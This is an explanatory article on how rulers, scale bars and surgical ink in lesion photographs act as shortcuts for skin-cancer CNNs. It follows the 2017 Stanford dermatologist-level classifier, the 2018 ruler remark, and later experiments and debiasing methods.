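# Rulers as a confounder in AI skin-cancer classification

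## The 2017 Stanford classifier and its claim to match dermatologists

A skin-cancer classifier is a computer program that estimates from a photograph how likely a lesion (a mole, spot or growth) is to be cancer. It learns from photographs labelled with a diagnosis, and it can use anything in them that helps predict that diagnosis. This can include a confounder, which is a feature of the image that correlates with the diagnosis in the data but is not part of the disease. One possible confounder is the ruler that a doctor lays beside a lesion to record its size. In 2018, a Stanford group reported that its classifier was more likely to call a lesion malignant when the photograph contained a ruler. Three of the report's five authors had also worked on a much-publicised classifier that Stanford researchers presented in *Nature* in January 2017, claiming that it performed on a par with dermatologists.

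Doctors begin diagnosing skin cancer by examining the lesion with the naked eye and often by dermoscopy, which is viewing or photographing the skin through a lighted magnifier that shows structures below the surface. If they still suspect cancer, they take a tissue sample, or biopsy, for a pathologist to examine under a microscope. *Dermatologist-level classification of skin cancer with deep neural networks* (Esteva, Kuprel and colleagues, *Nature*, 2017) reports that melanoma, the cancer of the pigment cells, accounts for fewer than 5% of skin cancers in the United States but about three quarters of the deaths. Five-year survival drops from over 99% when doctors find melanoma at the earliest stage to about 14% at the latest, so a program that could reliably screen photographs would be useful, particularly where dermatologists are scarce.

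### How a network learns from labelled photographs

The Stanford program was a convolutional neural network (CNN), a program that learns from labelled images which pixel patterns go with which label. A computer stores a colour photograph as a grid of numbers. A CNN passes small filters over this grid. Each filter is made of adjustable numbers called weights and gives a high output where the pixels under it fit its pattern. A second layer of filters works on the outputs of the first, and so on through many layers. The front layers learn to detect general features such as edges and blobs of colour, while the back layers become specific to the classes in the training data (Brinker, Hekler and colleagues, 2018, *Skin Cancer Classification Using Convolutional Neural Networks*). The final layer gives a probability for each diagnosis.

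Training sets the network's filters automatically. The network receives a photograph and outputs its probabilities, and an algorithm called backpropagation calculates, for every weight, whether a slightly higher or lower value would have brought the output closer to the correct label. The training program adjusts the weights accordingly and moves on to the next images, going through the collection many times. The label applies to the whole photograph, and nothing in this procedure marks which pixels belong to the lesion and which to healthy skin, a shadow or a ruler, so a pattern anywhere in the frame can come to affect the output if it helps predict the label.

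### Sensitivity, specificity and AUC

The network outputs a probability of malignancy for each new lesion, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a lesion is called malignant. Suppose a classifier gives four malignant lesions scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and five benign lesions scores of 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. With the threshold at 0.5, it correctly identifies three of the four malignant lesions, so its sensitivity (the share of malignant lesions it calls malignant) is 75%. It correctly identifies four of the five benign lesions, so its specificity (the share of benign lesions it calls benign) is 80%. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 raises sensitivity to 100% and reduces specificity to 60%.

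Moving the threshold from 0 to 1 traces a curve of sensitivity against specificity. The area under that curve, the AUC, summarizes the classifier's performance across all thresholds, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. It also equals the proportion of malignant–benign pairs in which the malignant lesion has the higher score, here 17 of 20 pairs, or 0.85. The AUC differs from accuracy, which at the 0.5 threshold is 78% (seven of the nine lesions). A doctor who answers only yes or no has no threshold to move, so appears on such a plot as a single point.

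### Data and training

Esteva and colleagues started with Inception v3, a CNN designed by Google and already trained on about 1.28 million everyday pictures to recognise 1,000 kinds of object. They removed its last layer and retrained the whole network on images of skin. This practice, called transfer learning, works because edge and colour detectors developed on everyday pictures are also useful for classifying moles.

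The skin dataset held 129,450 clinical images, 3,374 of them dermoscopic, and covered 2,032 diseases. The images came from 18 online repositories that clinicians had curated and from Stanford's own clinical data. It was not a tidy collection. Brett Kuprel, one of the two lead authors, recalled in Stanford News' *Deep learning algorithm does as well as dermatologists in identifying skin cancer* that the labels alone were in several languages, among them German, Arabic and Latin. Dermatologists had labelled the images in the open repositories, but not always with a biopsy behind the label. The authors assigned 127,463 images to training and validation and kept 1,942 with biopsy results for testing. (These add up to 129,405, a gap of 45 images that the authors do not explain.)

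Some of the 2,032 diseases had very few pictures. Dermatologists therefore arranged the diseases in a tree by clinical and visual similarity, and an algorithm divided the tree into 757 training classes that were specific but still had enough pictures to learn from. The program calculates the probability of a broader category by adding the probabilities of the classes beneath it. For example, if three subtypes of melanoma receive 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the probability of melanoma is 0.6. When sorting diseases into nine categories, the network trained on the finer classes reached 55.4% accuracy, compared with 48.9% for one trained directly on the nine categories.

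Esteva and colleagues first gave two dermatologists the same classification tasks as the network, on 180 validation images each. With three categories (benign, malignant, and not a growth), the network averaged 72.1% accuracy and the dermatologists scored 65.6% and 66.0%. With nine categories, the dermatologists scored 53.3% and 55.0%, about as well as the network. Esteva and colleagues call this comparison inconclusive because the answers counted as correct were often another dermatologist's opinion, and they based their claim on a different test.

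### The comparison with dermatologists

The main test used only lesions with a biopsy result and narrowed the problem to two distinctions. One was between keratinocyte carcinomas, the most common skin cancers, and seborrheic keratoses, harmless growths that can resemble them. The other was between melanomas and benign nevi, or ordinary moles. The researchers ran the melanoma test twice, once with standard photographs and once with dermoscopic images, and used the same network for all three tasks.

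| Task | Images in the comparison | Dermatologists | Larger test set, network only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carcinoma or seborrheic keratosis | 135 (65 malignant, 70 benign) | 25 | 707 (450 malignant, 257 benign) |
| Melanoma or nevus, photographs | 130 (33 malignant, 97 benign) | 22 | 225 (58 malignant, 167 benign) |
| Melanoma or nevus, dermoscopy | 111 (71 malignant, 40 benign) | 21 | 1,010 (88 malignant, 922 benign) |

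The participants were board-certified dermatologists, who said for each image whether they would biopsy or treat the lesion, or reassure the patient. Choosing "biopsy or treat" counted as judging the lesion malignant, and each doctor appeared as a point plotted beside the network's curve.

The network's AUC was above 0.91 in all three tasks, and most of the dermatologists' points fell below its curve. On the larger sets, the AUC changed by less than 0.03. Brinker and colleagues list AUCs of 0.96 for carcinoma, 0.96 for melanoma in photographs and 0.94 for melanoma in dermoscopy, apparently for the larger sets. Esteva and colleagues described the network in their abstract as "on par with all tested experts", but wrote in a figure caption that it outperformed the average dermatologist.

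The comparison with the average dermatologist needs some care because the 2017 study averaged the doctors' sensitivities and specificities separately. Two equally skilled doctors, one cautious (sensitivity 95%, specificity 60%) and one reluctant to biopsy (60% and 95%), can lie on the same outward-bending ROC curve. Their average, 77.5% on each measure, falls inside that curve and describes a worse doctor than either. In *Docs are ROCs*, Oakden-Rayner and Palmer (2020) instead fitted a summary curve to the results of the 22 dermatologists in the photographic melanoma test. The AUC was 0.97 for the dermatologists (95% confidence interval 0.96 to 0.98) and 0.94 for the network, which would put the dermatologists ahead. The dermatologists' figure is rough, since Oakden-Rayner and Palmer read the results off the published plot by eye, and an area computed from yes-or-no answers depends on the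 shape of the fitted curve. Still, it makes "on par" look like a safer summary of this test than "outperforms".

### What the design controlled and what it left open

Medical collections often hold several photographs of the same lesion, and a network trained on one can recognise another without having learned anything general. To guard against this familiar source of error, Esteva and colleagues linked related pictures using the camera data stored in the image files, information from the repositories and an automatic search for look-alike images. They then kept each linked group entirely within either the training or the validation set. They also report that no lesion appeared in both the test sets and the training or validation data. The network still outperformed the dermatologists' average when the question was instead whether each lesion was malignant or benign, by roughly one standard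 deviation in each task.

Keeping images of the same lesion out of both the training and test sets does not ensure that the two sets came from different sources. The test images came from Stanford Hospital, the Edinburgh Dermofit Library and the archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), a public collection of dermoscopic images. The paper describes these as independent repositories, but it lists the same three among the sources of the whole dataset and does not say how many training images each supplied. If the 3,374 dermoscopic images include the 1,010 in the test set, 2,364 were left for training, and many of those probably came from ISIC. Shared sources matter for confounders because each clinic has its own habits of lighting, framing and measuring. A network that has learned those habits will do well on new lesions from the same clinic and may do worse elsewhere.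 *What is AI?* (Du‐Harpur, Watt and colleagues, 2020) lists training and testing on images from the same sources among the biases that favour networks in such studies.

Outsiders could not easily look for such patterns. The Stanford team had used the training and validation images under restrictions and did not make them public, although it pointed readers to ISIC and Edinburgh for the test sets. *Enhanced classifier training to improve precision of a convolutional neural network*, a 2019 paper, says reproduction is impossible because neither the test nor the training data were public. That claim is too strong for the test images, but it is right about the training images, so nobody could count how many of those contained a ruler without the team's help. The team did publish saliency maps, which show the pixels that most affected the output, for nine example images.

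The dermatologists had only one image of each lesion, with no patient history and no chance to examine the rest of the skin. Du‐Harpur and colleagues point out that dermatologists neither train nor usually work that way, and that a decision to biopsy is a judgement of risk, not a diagnosis of cancer. It is prudent to biopsy a mole with a 10% chance of melanoma, but the scoring counts every benign mole chosen for biopsy as an error.

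The test was also easier than diagnosis in a clinic. Each image was known to show either an epidermal lesion (the carcinoma task) or a melanocytic one (the melanoma tasks), so the researchers used only the training classes from the relevant family. The test therefore did not measure whether the network could distinguish a melanoma from a seborrheic keratosis, a confusion that clinicians cannot rule out in advance.

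"Dermatologist-level classification of skin cancer with deep neural networks" reports that 140 images were drawn at random from each larger set, after which a dermatologist who was not taking the test discarded those with too little resolution. Melanomas made up 9% of the full dermoscopic set, so a simple random draw would have contained about 12. The dermatologists were shown 71, or 64% of the images in that test, so the draw was presumably balanced in a way that the paper does not describe. Sensitivity and specificity do not depend directly on the proportion of cancers, but neither proportion need match that of an ordinary clinic, and a benign lesion with a biopsy result is usually one that somebody already found suspicious.

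The 2017 work included no trial with patients. Esteva and colleagues wrote that further research "is necessary to evaluate performance in a real-world, clinical setting", and that it would have to cover the full range of lesions doctors see in typical practice. They also acknowledged that a dermatologist's impression draws on more than the look of an isolated lesion.

### How the press reported it

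The headline of the university's announcement said the algorithm did "as well as dermatologists", without specifying that the comparison was limited to images. In the article itself, Stanford News quoted Susan Swetter, a dermatologist and co-author, who said that "rigorous prospective validation" was needed before any clinical use. Other outlets simplified more. *Stanford’s Artificial Intelligence Is Nearly as Good as Your Dermatologist* (Mukherjee, 2017), in *Fortune*, misreported the AUC as an "accuracy rate" of about 91%. Smithsonian Magazine's *Robo-Dermatologist Diagnoses Skin Cancer With Expert Accuracy* reported that the network identified 96% of malignant and 90% of benign lesions in the melanoma test, compared with 95% and 76% for the human experts, but omitted that the network's figures apply to only one choice of threshold. It also wrongly said that the 21 dermatologists had confirmed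 the diagnoses, when they were taking the test themselves. The article did include a warning from Evelina Gabasova, a computational biologist at Cambridge, that the network had trained on clinical images of similar quality, which a photo from a patient's phone might not match.

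## What the Stanford authors reported about rulers in 2018

The published report about rulers is a few sentences in *Automated Classification of Skin Lesions* (2018), a three-page commentary in the *Journal of Investigative Dermatology*. The commentary replied to two letters about automated skin diagnosis and did not report an experiment. Kuprel, Novoa and Ko, who had worked on the 2017 *Nature* paper, wrote it with Narla and Sarin, who had not.

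Alex (2023), in *AI and the ruler*, a post on the blog Weird Universe, quotes at length the passage in which Narla and colleagues discuss how little skin photographs are standardised. They argue that training has to include the variation found in practice, such as odd camera angles, blur, different lighting, pen marks and rulers, because an algorithm will otherwise base its decisions on those features. They give rulers as an example, having noticed that "the algorithm appeared more likely to interpret images with rulers as malignant". They explain that images with rulers were more likely to be malignant in their dataset.

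Roberto Novoa, the Stanford dermatologist who proposed the project, had already described the problem in a 2017 interview with The Daily Beast. He described it again in 2018 in Dermatology Times' *The artificial brain as doctor*, calling it "just a small example" of how biases in data reach an algorithm. Both interviews are about the network in the 2017 *Nature* paper, whereas the commentary refers only to "our work" and "our dataset". The commentary is probably about the same network, though it could be about an earlier or later version. Esteva and colleagues did not mention rulers in the *Nature* paper.

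### How a ruler comes to predict cancer

Novoa gave The Daily Beast the fullest explanation. Dermatologists tend to measure a lesion with a ruler only when they are concerned that it might be a tumour, and the ruler sometimes ends up in the photograph. These lesions turn out to be cancer more often than unmeasured ones, so rulers appear disproportionately in the collection's images of malignant lesions.

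Training turns this pattern into a shortcut, a rule that works on the network's own data but can fail elsewhere. When a training image shows a malignant lesion with a ruler, backpropagation strengthens the weights that respond to rulers and raise the malignancy score. Images of benign lesions with rulers have the opposite effect, but there are too few of them to cancel out the malignant ones. Rulers are also easy to detect because of their long straight edges and evenly spaced marks. Esteva and colleagues randomly rotated, cropped and sometimes flipped their training images to make the network less dependent on how a photograph was framed. Cropping would have removed some rulers near the edge of the frame, but rotation would only have helped the network recognise rulers at any angle.

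The explanation assumes that doctors choose which lesions to measure. Dermatology Times covered a small survey at Northwestern University in which 92% of the 12 dermatologists, presumably 11 of them, carried rulers. If nearly every dermatologist carries a ruler, its presence in a photograph probably reflects a decision about that lesion. However, rulers could also be associated with malignancy without any such decision. The Stanford images came from many sources, and a hospital that measured every lesion and mostly saw referred cancers would have contributed many malignant images with rulers.

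Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretations are Useful*, noticed the same association in images from the ISIC archive but explained it slightly differently. They write that doctors often want to show a reference for size if they have diagnosed a lesion as cancerous. The ruler is then added after the diagnosis and reveals it, whereas in Novoa's version it is added beforehand and reflects a doctor's suspicion, which may be wrong. A network that relied on rulers added after diagnosis would not have that clue for new patients, whose lesions have not been diagnosed yet.

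### Whether the ruler is a confounder

In epidemiology, a confounder is a common cause of two things, which makes them correlate even if neither affects the other. For example, smoking is a confounder in studies of coffee and lung cancer. Smokers tend to drink more coffee, so coffee drinkers would have higher rates of lung cancer even if coffee were harmless.

Like the coffee, the ruler is not a confounder in this strict sense. The doctor's suspicion links it to the diagnosis, and how it does so depends on where the label came from. Many of the Stanford training images were labelled only by a dermatologist's opinion. For those images, suspicion could lead to both the ruler and the label "malignant", so suspicion was a confounder in the textbook sense. But suspicion cannot change a biopsy result. When the label comes from a biopsy, the disease affects how the lesion looks, which makes the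 doctor suspicious, and the doctor then uses a ruler. This link exists only while doctors measure selectively. Machine-learning researchers, including Rieger and colleagues, often use "confounder" more loosely to mean the misleading feature.

A ruler can also provide real diagnostic information. Without a scale, a viewer cannot tell from a close-up whether a mole is 3 or 12 millimetres across, and *Federated and Transfer Learning Methods for the Classification of Melanoma* includes a diameter above 6 millimetres in the ABCDE rule, a checklist of warning signs. A network could therefore use the presence of a ruler, or it could use the marks to judge size, which would be medically sound. Judging size would be difficult for the Stanford network, which received every image at 299 by 299 pixels. If a photograph covered 10 centimetres of skin, each millimetre would be about three pixels wide. The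 Stanford authors' remark concerns images with rulers in general, so presence seems the more likely cue, though the remark does not exclude size. Removing the rulers from the photographs would remove both cues.

### A worked example

In their passage on rulers, Narla and colleagues do not say how common rulers were. Rieger and colleagues give figures for a different dataset, ISIC. In what they call "a very rough cursory count", 13% of the malignant images and 5% of the benign ones contained some sort of measure, which may include scale bars as well as physical rulers. Applied to 1,000 images of which 20% are malignant, these rates give the following numbers.

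| | With ruler | Without ruler | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant | 26 | 174 | 200 |
| Benign | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Share malignant | 39% | 19% | 20% |

A ruler is 2.6 times as common in malignant images as in benign ones (13% versus 5%), so seeing one multiplies the odds of cancer by 2.6. With 200 malignant and 800 benign images, a ruler raises the odds from 0.25 to 0.65, and the probability from 20% to 39%. The absence of a ruler lowers the probability only to 19%. These results depend on how common cancer is in the collection. Rieger and colleagues had 2,282 malignant images among 21,654, about 10.5%, and at that rate a ruler would raise the probability to only 23%.

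A program that looked only for rulers would do barely better than chance, with a sensitivity of 13%, a specificity of 95% and an AUC of 0.54. But rulers can still improve the scores of a network that also examines the lesion. Without rulers, the network would score some pairs of one malignant and one benign lesion equally. If the same ruler rates apply to these pairs, only the malignant lesion has a ruler in about 12.4% of them (0.13 × 0.95), and only the benign one does in about 4.4% (0.87 × 0.05). A network that adds a little to the score for a ruler will therefore break these ties correctly almost three times as often as wrongly, which will raise its AUC.

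Treating a ruler as a sign of cancer works equally well on new images from the same sources. If the test set has the same association between rulers and cancer, this shortcut raises the score, which looks like better diagnosis. The Stanford team separated photographs by lesion, but that doesn't prevent the problem because the association holds across different lesions.

The shortcut becomes a problem when doctors' measuring habits change. Suppose the network would give a mole a 30% probability of malignancy from its appearance alone, and about 53% with a ruler beside it. In a clinic where doctors measure every lesion, the odds for each one rise by the same factor. The order of the scores and the AUC stay the same, but more benign moles cross a threshold set at 50%, so specificity falls. If rulers appear beside only some lesions, for reasons unrelated to suspicion, the order also gets worse.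 A patient's phone photograph would usually have no ruler, so the same mole would score about 28%. That change is small at the ISIC rates, but it would be larger if rulers were more common beside cancers in the training data.

Narla and colleagues recommend including this variation in the training images. The added photographs need to include benign lesions with rulers, because more photographs that repeated the old pattern would not break the association. In the example above, adding 74 such benign images would bring the benign rate up to 13% as well.

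### The 2017 saliency maps

Esteva and colleagues at Stanford had already written in 2017 that their network gave the lesions "most of its attention" and disregarded the healthy skin and anything else around them. They based this on saliency maps for nine images. To make each map, they used backpropagation to calculate how much a tiny change in each of a pixel's red, green and blue values would alter the network's error, then added the three amounts, ignoring their signs. The darker a pixel in the map, the greater its influence.

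This and the later remark about rulers could both be true, though they seem to conflict. The maps covered one example from each of nine disease categories, all from a single online library, DermQuest, and Esteva and colleagues do not mention a ruler in any of them. If rulers were as common as in the ISIC example, nine images drawn at random would have a slightly better than even chance of containing no rulers. The claim was also about "most" of the network's attention, and a network can rely mainly on the lesion while still giving some weight to a ruler.

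The method measures the effect of tiny changes, which can be very different from the effect of removing an object. For example, if part of the network detects rulers and its output is already at its maximum, making the ruler slightly fainter changes nothing. The ruler's pixels then look unimportant on the map, even though removing the whole ruler would lower the malignancy score. A map also cannot highlight an absent ruler, even if its absence has lowered the score.

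Rieger and colleagues note that many explanation methods "have been poorly evaluated so far", which casts doubt on their usefulness. Their own heatmaps for two networks trained on ISIC images highlighted rulers, and they concluded that both networks had learned to exploit them. This makes the Stanford explanation more believable, but the evidence comes from a few example images and from networks other than Stanford's.

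### What the observation leaves out

The Stanford authors reported that images with rulers more often showed malignant lesions and that the algorithm more often classified those images as malignant. The second finding would follow from the first even if rulers had no effect on the algorithm's output, because any reasonably accurate classifier will label a larger share of images malignant in a group with a higher proportion of cancers.

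The worked example shows how large this effect can be. A network that cannot detect rulers and has a sensitivity and specificity of 90% would call about 27 of the 66 images with rulers malignant (23 of the 26 cancers and 4 of the 40 benign lesions), or 42%. It would call about 233 of the 934 images without rulers malignant, or 25%. Somebody who looked only at these percentages might well conclude that rulers had influenced the network.

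Restricting the comparison to benign lesions would help, but not enough, because doctors measure the benign lesions that look worrying, and a network is most likely to misjudge those even without a ruler. A convincing test has to change only the ruler, for example by painting it out and running the same photograph through the network again. The authors may have checked something like this before writing that the algorithm had "learned" the association, but neither the ruler passage nor Novoa's two interviews describe such a test. They also don't give the number of rulers, the size of the effect, or a recalculated comparison with dermatologists.

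At least one reader of the *Nature* paper asked in an online post whether anyone had done "a proper analysis" of the ruler's effect. Altmetric, a service that tracks online mentions of research, collected the post.

The authors' explanation is still the most natural one, because CNNs use any feature that helps predict the label, and the authors had worked with this network and its data. But their remark only identifies a likely cause and does not establish how much it mattered.

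### What follows for the 2017 comparison

If the network did use rulers, part of its score in 2017 may have come from doctors' measuring habits. Nobody can say how large a part without knowing how often rulers appeared in the test images. The AUC of a yes-or-no cue is the average of its sensitivity and specificity. For rulers alone to reach 0.91, the level the network exceeded in all three tasks, they would have to appear in something like 91% of the malignant images and only 9% of the benign ones. That is a gap of 82 percentage points, compared with 8 in the rough ISIC count. The Stanford gap could have been much larger than the ISIC gap, but nothing Novoa or his co-authors reported suggests it was anywhere near 82 points.

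A much smaller contribution from rulers could still affect the comparison with dermatologists, which was close enough that the choice of averaging method could change whether the network or the dermatologists did better. However, the dermatologists saw the same photographs, including the rulers. They would know why a colleague might have measured a lesion and could take the ruler as a hint, perhaps without noticing. They could also use it to judge size more easily than the network could, because Esteva and colleagues gave them larger versions of the images.

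The dermatologists could therefore see the rulers too. The network may have been better able to judge how much weight to give them, because its training images shared sources with the test images and it could learn how strongly rulers were associated with cancer there. The dermatologists had no such preparation. Esteva and colleagues do not report whether rulers influenced the dermatologists' answers, and removing the rulers might have lowered the dermatologists' scores as well as the network's.

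The scores still record how the network did on those images, but the ruler remark makes them weaker evidence that the network is good at reading lesions, or that it would do equally well in clinics that use rulers differently.

### The "ruler detector"

Novoa and his co-authors said only that a ruler made the network more likely to call a lesion malignant. Later versions of the story often claim much more. *Ruler* (2024), a post on a doctor's blog, says that the Stanford team had accidentally trained a "ruler detector" that called cancer whenever there was a ruler. At the ISIC rates, a program that detected only rulers would miss 87% of cancers. The post also calls the network a "rules-based algorithm", although nobody had written a rule about rulers and the network would have learned any such rule from the training data.

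Alex quotes another version of the story before tracing it to the commentary. According to that version, saliency methods revealed that a ruler was the most influential feature for the model. The passage from the commentary does not rank features or mention saliency maps. Esteva and colleagues published saliency maps in 2017 as evidence that the network relied mainly on lesions.

On Twitter, the cardiologist Eric Topol called the ruler in the *Nature* paper the "classic medical neural net fake out", and Altmetric collected dozens of reposts. His wording could easily make readers think the paper's main result was an illusion, though nobody at Stanford had reported that.

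Cancerworld reports the content accurately but presents the ruler passage as a spoken quotation from Justin Ko. The wording is almost identical to that of the commentary, which the article cites just beforehand, so the passage should not count as an independent account. Genetic Literacy Project's *‘Long-promised AI revolution’ in healthcare delayed by shortcomings*, an excerpt from an opinion piece, is more careful than most retellings. It does not name the Stanford network and says only that an algorithm "may well leverage this association" between rulers and cancer.

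## Experiments with rulers, scale bars and ink in other classifiers

The closest published test of the Stanford remark used a different classifier, and scale bars instead of rulers. A scale bar is a measuring scale that a dermoscope shows in the image or that software adds afterwards. In *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021) digitally added bars from different manufacturers to dermoscopic images of 130 lesions (107 benign nevi and 23 melanomas). This gave them six sets with bars and one without, or 910 images in all. They ran every image through Moleanalyzer-pro, a CNN that the German company FotoFinder sells in Europe for recognising melanoma. It was trained on more than 150,000 images.

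### The same lesions with and without a scale bar

Without a scale bar, the classifier caught 20 of the 23 melanomas (a sensitivity of 87.0%) and wrongly called 13 of the 107 nevi malignant (a specificity of 87.9%). Its AUC was 0.953. The bars hardly affected sensitivity, which ranged from 87.0% to 95.7%, a difference of two melanomas. But four of the six bars cut specificity to between 0% and 43.9%. The mildest of those four raised the number of false alarms from 13 to 60. With the worst, the classifier called every nevus malignant and still missed at least one melanoma.

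These errors must come from the bars because nothing else changed. Unlike the Stanford observation, this experiment compared each lesion with itself, keeping the skin, lighting, camera angle and network weights the same.

The AUC fell significantly with only two of the bars, to 0.848 and 0.520. The other two bars that reduced specificity therefore seem to have raised the scores of nevi and melanomas by similar amounts, which pushes nevi over the threshold but mostly keeps the lesions in the same order. With only 23 melanomas, the test could also have missed a modest fall in AUC. A clinic that always used one of these other two bars could in principle correct for it with a higher threshold. No threshold would correct for the bar that lowered the AUC to 0.520, which is close to chance.

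The experiment shows that the bars caused the errors, but not why the classifier responded to them. It may have learned from its training images that bars go with melanoma, as the Stanford researchers believed theirs had done with rulers, or an unfamiliar object in the frame may have disrupted its classification. Two of the bars did not significantly lower specificity, which suggests that a bar's design matters and not just its presence. Winkler and colleagues recommend leaving scale bars out of images meant for a CNN unless something has been done to counteract their effect.

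### Surgical ink

Winkler and several of the same colleagues had already tested the violet ink that doctors use to mark skin before surgery. For *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019), they photographed 130 lesions, again 107 nevi and 23 melanomas, with and without ink on the surrounding skin, then cropped the ink out of the pictures by hand. The classifier was again a CNN approved as a medical device in Europe, this one trained on more than 120,000 dermoscopic images.

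| Images | Sensitivity | Specificity | Nevi called malignant | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 95.7% | 84.1% | 17 of 107 | 0.969 |
| With ink | 100% | 45.8% | 58 of 107 | 0.922 |
| Cropped | 100% | 97.2% | 3 of 107 | 0.993 |

The ink raised the false-positive rate (100% minus the specificity) from 15.9% to 54.2%. This increase of 38.3 percentage points can be rounded to "about 40 percentage points", but "40% more false positives" would be wrong, because the number of false positives more than tripled. The ink also brought the one missed melanoma over the threshold, which on its own would look like an improvement.

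This comparison is a little less controlled than the one with scale bars, since a second photograph can differ slightly in angle or lighting. Such small differences seem unlikely to explain the 41 extra false alarms. Photographs of real ink on real skin are also closer to the images the classifier would process in a clinic.

The cropped images produced three false alarms, compared with 17 for the original photographs without ink. Perhaps other things around the lesion had also been causing errors, or perhaps the classifier does better when the lesion fills more of the frame. Either way, comparing the inked images with the cropped ones overstates the effect of ink, so the better comparison is with the unmarked photographs.

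Heatmaps made by backpropagation also linked the blue markings to the false positives. The team suggested that ink was more common beside melanomas in the training images, so the network learned to associate the two. The Stanford researchers gave the same explanation for rulers, but this team had first shown by experiment that the marking changed the diagnosis.

### Training a network to ignore an artefact

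A clinic can avoid ink and scale bars in new photographs, but many photographs in old collections contain them. Several groups have therefore tried to change how classifiers are trained.

Rieger and colleagues did this by penalising a network for using parts of the image that they had marked as irrelevant. They added a second term to the prediction error that ordinary training minimises:

total error = prediction error + λ × explanation error

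To calculate the explanation error, the method splits the network's output into contributions from the marked pixels and from everything else, tracking both layer by layer. The marked pixels should contribute nothing, so any positive or negative contribution from them counts as an error. The number λ sets how heavily this error is weighted relative to a wrong diagnosis. When λ is zero, training proceeds as usual.

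They tried the method on coloured patches, which appeared in about half of the benign ISIC images and in none of the malignant ones. They used a program to detect the patches as regions whose colour differed from light skin. The penalty raised the AUC slightly, from 0.87 to 0.89 on test images without patches and from 0.93 to 0.94 on the whole test set. Leaving the images with patches out of the training set did nearly as well, with AUCs of 0.88 and 0.93 respectively.

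Scores were higher on the whole test set probably because the lesions in the images with patches were easier to classify, rather than because the networks used the patches as a shortcut. The network trained without any patches also scored 0.93 on that set. A stricter test would have placed a patch beside a melanoma and checked whether the network then classified it as benign. Rieger and colleagues instead relied on heatmaps, in which the patches mattered less after the penalty.

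The repair did not cover rulers. Rieger and colleagues found that two networks used rulers, including the one with the penalty. This is to be expected, because the penalty applies only to regions that somebody has marked. Extending it to rulers would require a way to find them, and a search for oddly coloured regions might miss a thin or transparent scale.

Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020), in *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?*, labelled seven kinds of artefact by hand in 2,594 ISIC images and 872 images from the Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy, a teaching collection. The artefacts were dark corners, hair, gel borders, gel bubbles, rulers, ink and patches. Networks could detect these easily. One trained to find rulers reached an AUC of 0.982 on ISIC images, and 0.881 even with 90% of each image hidden. Its AUC was only 0.703 on the Atlas, so what it had learned about rulers was partly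 specific to ISIC.

Yet each artefact had only a modest correlation with whether the lesion was malignant. This did not easily explain an earlier finding by the same group, that a network could reach an AUC of 0.711 using information outside the lesion, when a black box over the lesion hid at least 70% of the image. When Bissoto and colleagues replaced the background of every image with the average of the training images, the AUC dropped to 0.598 on covered lesions and from 0.863 to 0.815 on uncovered ones. They suggest that the network may combine many weak clues into a strong one or, more likely in their view, use differences between cameras and procedures that people cannot see. If they are right, removing rulers and every other visible artefact would still leave other shortcuts.

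To test a remedy, they built what they call trap sets. They exaggerated the correlations between artefacts and diagnosis in the training images and reversed them in the test images, so a network that relied on the artefacts would do badly. They added seven small classifiers to the network, each of which learns to detect one artefact from the features that the main network extracts. Training adjusts those features to make the artefacts harder to detect, rather than easier as it normally would, so the features gradually lose information about the artefacts while the network still learns the diagnosis.

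The table shows the AUCs for ResNet-18, a fairly small CNN, including a version trained on the averaged backgrounds.

| Training | Trap test | Atlas, dermoscopic | Atlas, clinical photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.447 | 0.722 | 0.658 |
| Averaged background | 0.624 | 0.705 | not reported |
| Artefact unlearning | 0.514 | 0.760 | 0.682 |

The ordinary network did worse than chance on the trap test, as intended. Unlearning raised its score to roughly chance and also improved results on the Atlas, whose images came from elsewhere, by 2 to 4 points. Averaging the background helped more on the trap test but slightly lowered the score on the Atlas. It also cannot remove a ruler or a hair that lies across the lesion. Bissoto and colleagues conclude that such methods are not ready to solve the problem. The trap test combined all seven artefacts, so it did not measure how much of the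 failure was due to rulers.

### Letting users write the rule

Yan, Yu and colleagues (2023) tested rulers separately in *Towards Trustable Skin Cancer Diagnosis via Rewriting Model's Decision*. A program first groups images by which regions the network used, and a person names the suspicious groups, such as "rulers" or "dark corners". For each concept, 70 images with it and 70 without it are enough to find a corresponding direction in the network's internal features. The researchers then replace the network's last layer with one that works from scores for named concepts, including clinical ones that dermatologists use. A user can give this layer an instruction such as "never focus on rulers", and further training penalises the layer whenever a change in the ruler score would change the diagnosis.

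One dataset of 3,576 images has five parts, each with its own artefact. In the ruler part, every benign training image contained a ruler, but the test images did not follow this pattern. Accuracy there was 77.9% for the ordinary network and 80.4% after it was instructed to ignore rulers. Results varied by more than six percentage points between training runs, so a gain of 2.5 points is weak evidence that the instruction helped. In the part with dark corners, which were associated with melanoma, accuracy rose from 60.9% to 83.2%. Accuracy rose in all five parts, but a test in which the artefact no longer predicts the diagnosis is bound to favour a network that ignores it. Any loss of accuracy from ignoring the artefact would appear on images that still followed the training pattern.

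Yan and colleagues paired rulers with benign lesions in this dataset, the opposite of the pattern the Stanford group reported. They did so because a network they had examined, trained on ISIC images from 2019 and 2020, often seemed to use rulers as a sign that a lesion was benign. In the ISIC images that Rieger and colleagues counted, rulers were more common beside cancers. The two groups used different selections from the archive, and neither result is precise, but together they suggest that rulers can be associated with either benign lesions or cancers, depending on who took the photographs. A network that had learned to associate rulers with benign lesions would be more dangerous than one that associated them with cancer, because it would tend to miss cancers instead of raising false alarms.

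### Recent work on backgrounds and ink

Researchers in 2026 still treat rulers as a nuisance but do not always measure their effect. *CAMEO* (Attia and Mukherjee, 2026) uses HAM10000, a public set of 10,015 dermoscopic images in which a ruler often appears in the upper right corner. The method uses saliency maps to estimate where the lesion is, repaints everything else as synthetic skin in various tones, and trains the network on both the repainted and original images. Saliency was so high over the ruler that the method would have included it in the estimated lesion, so Attia and Mukherjee set the maps to zero in that corner.

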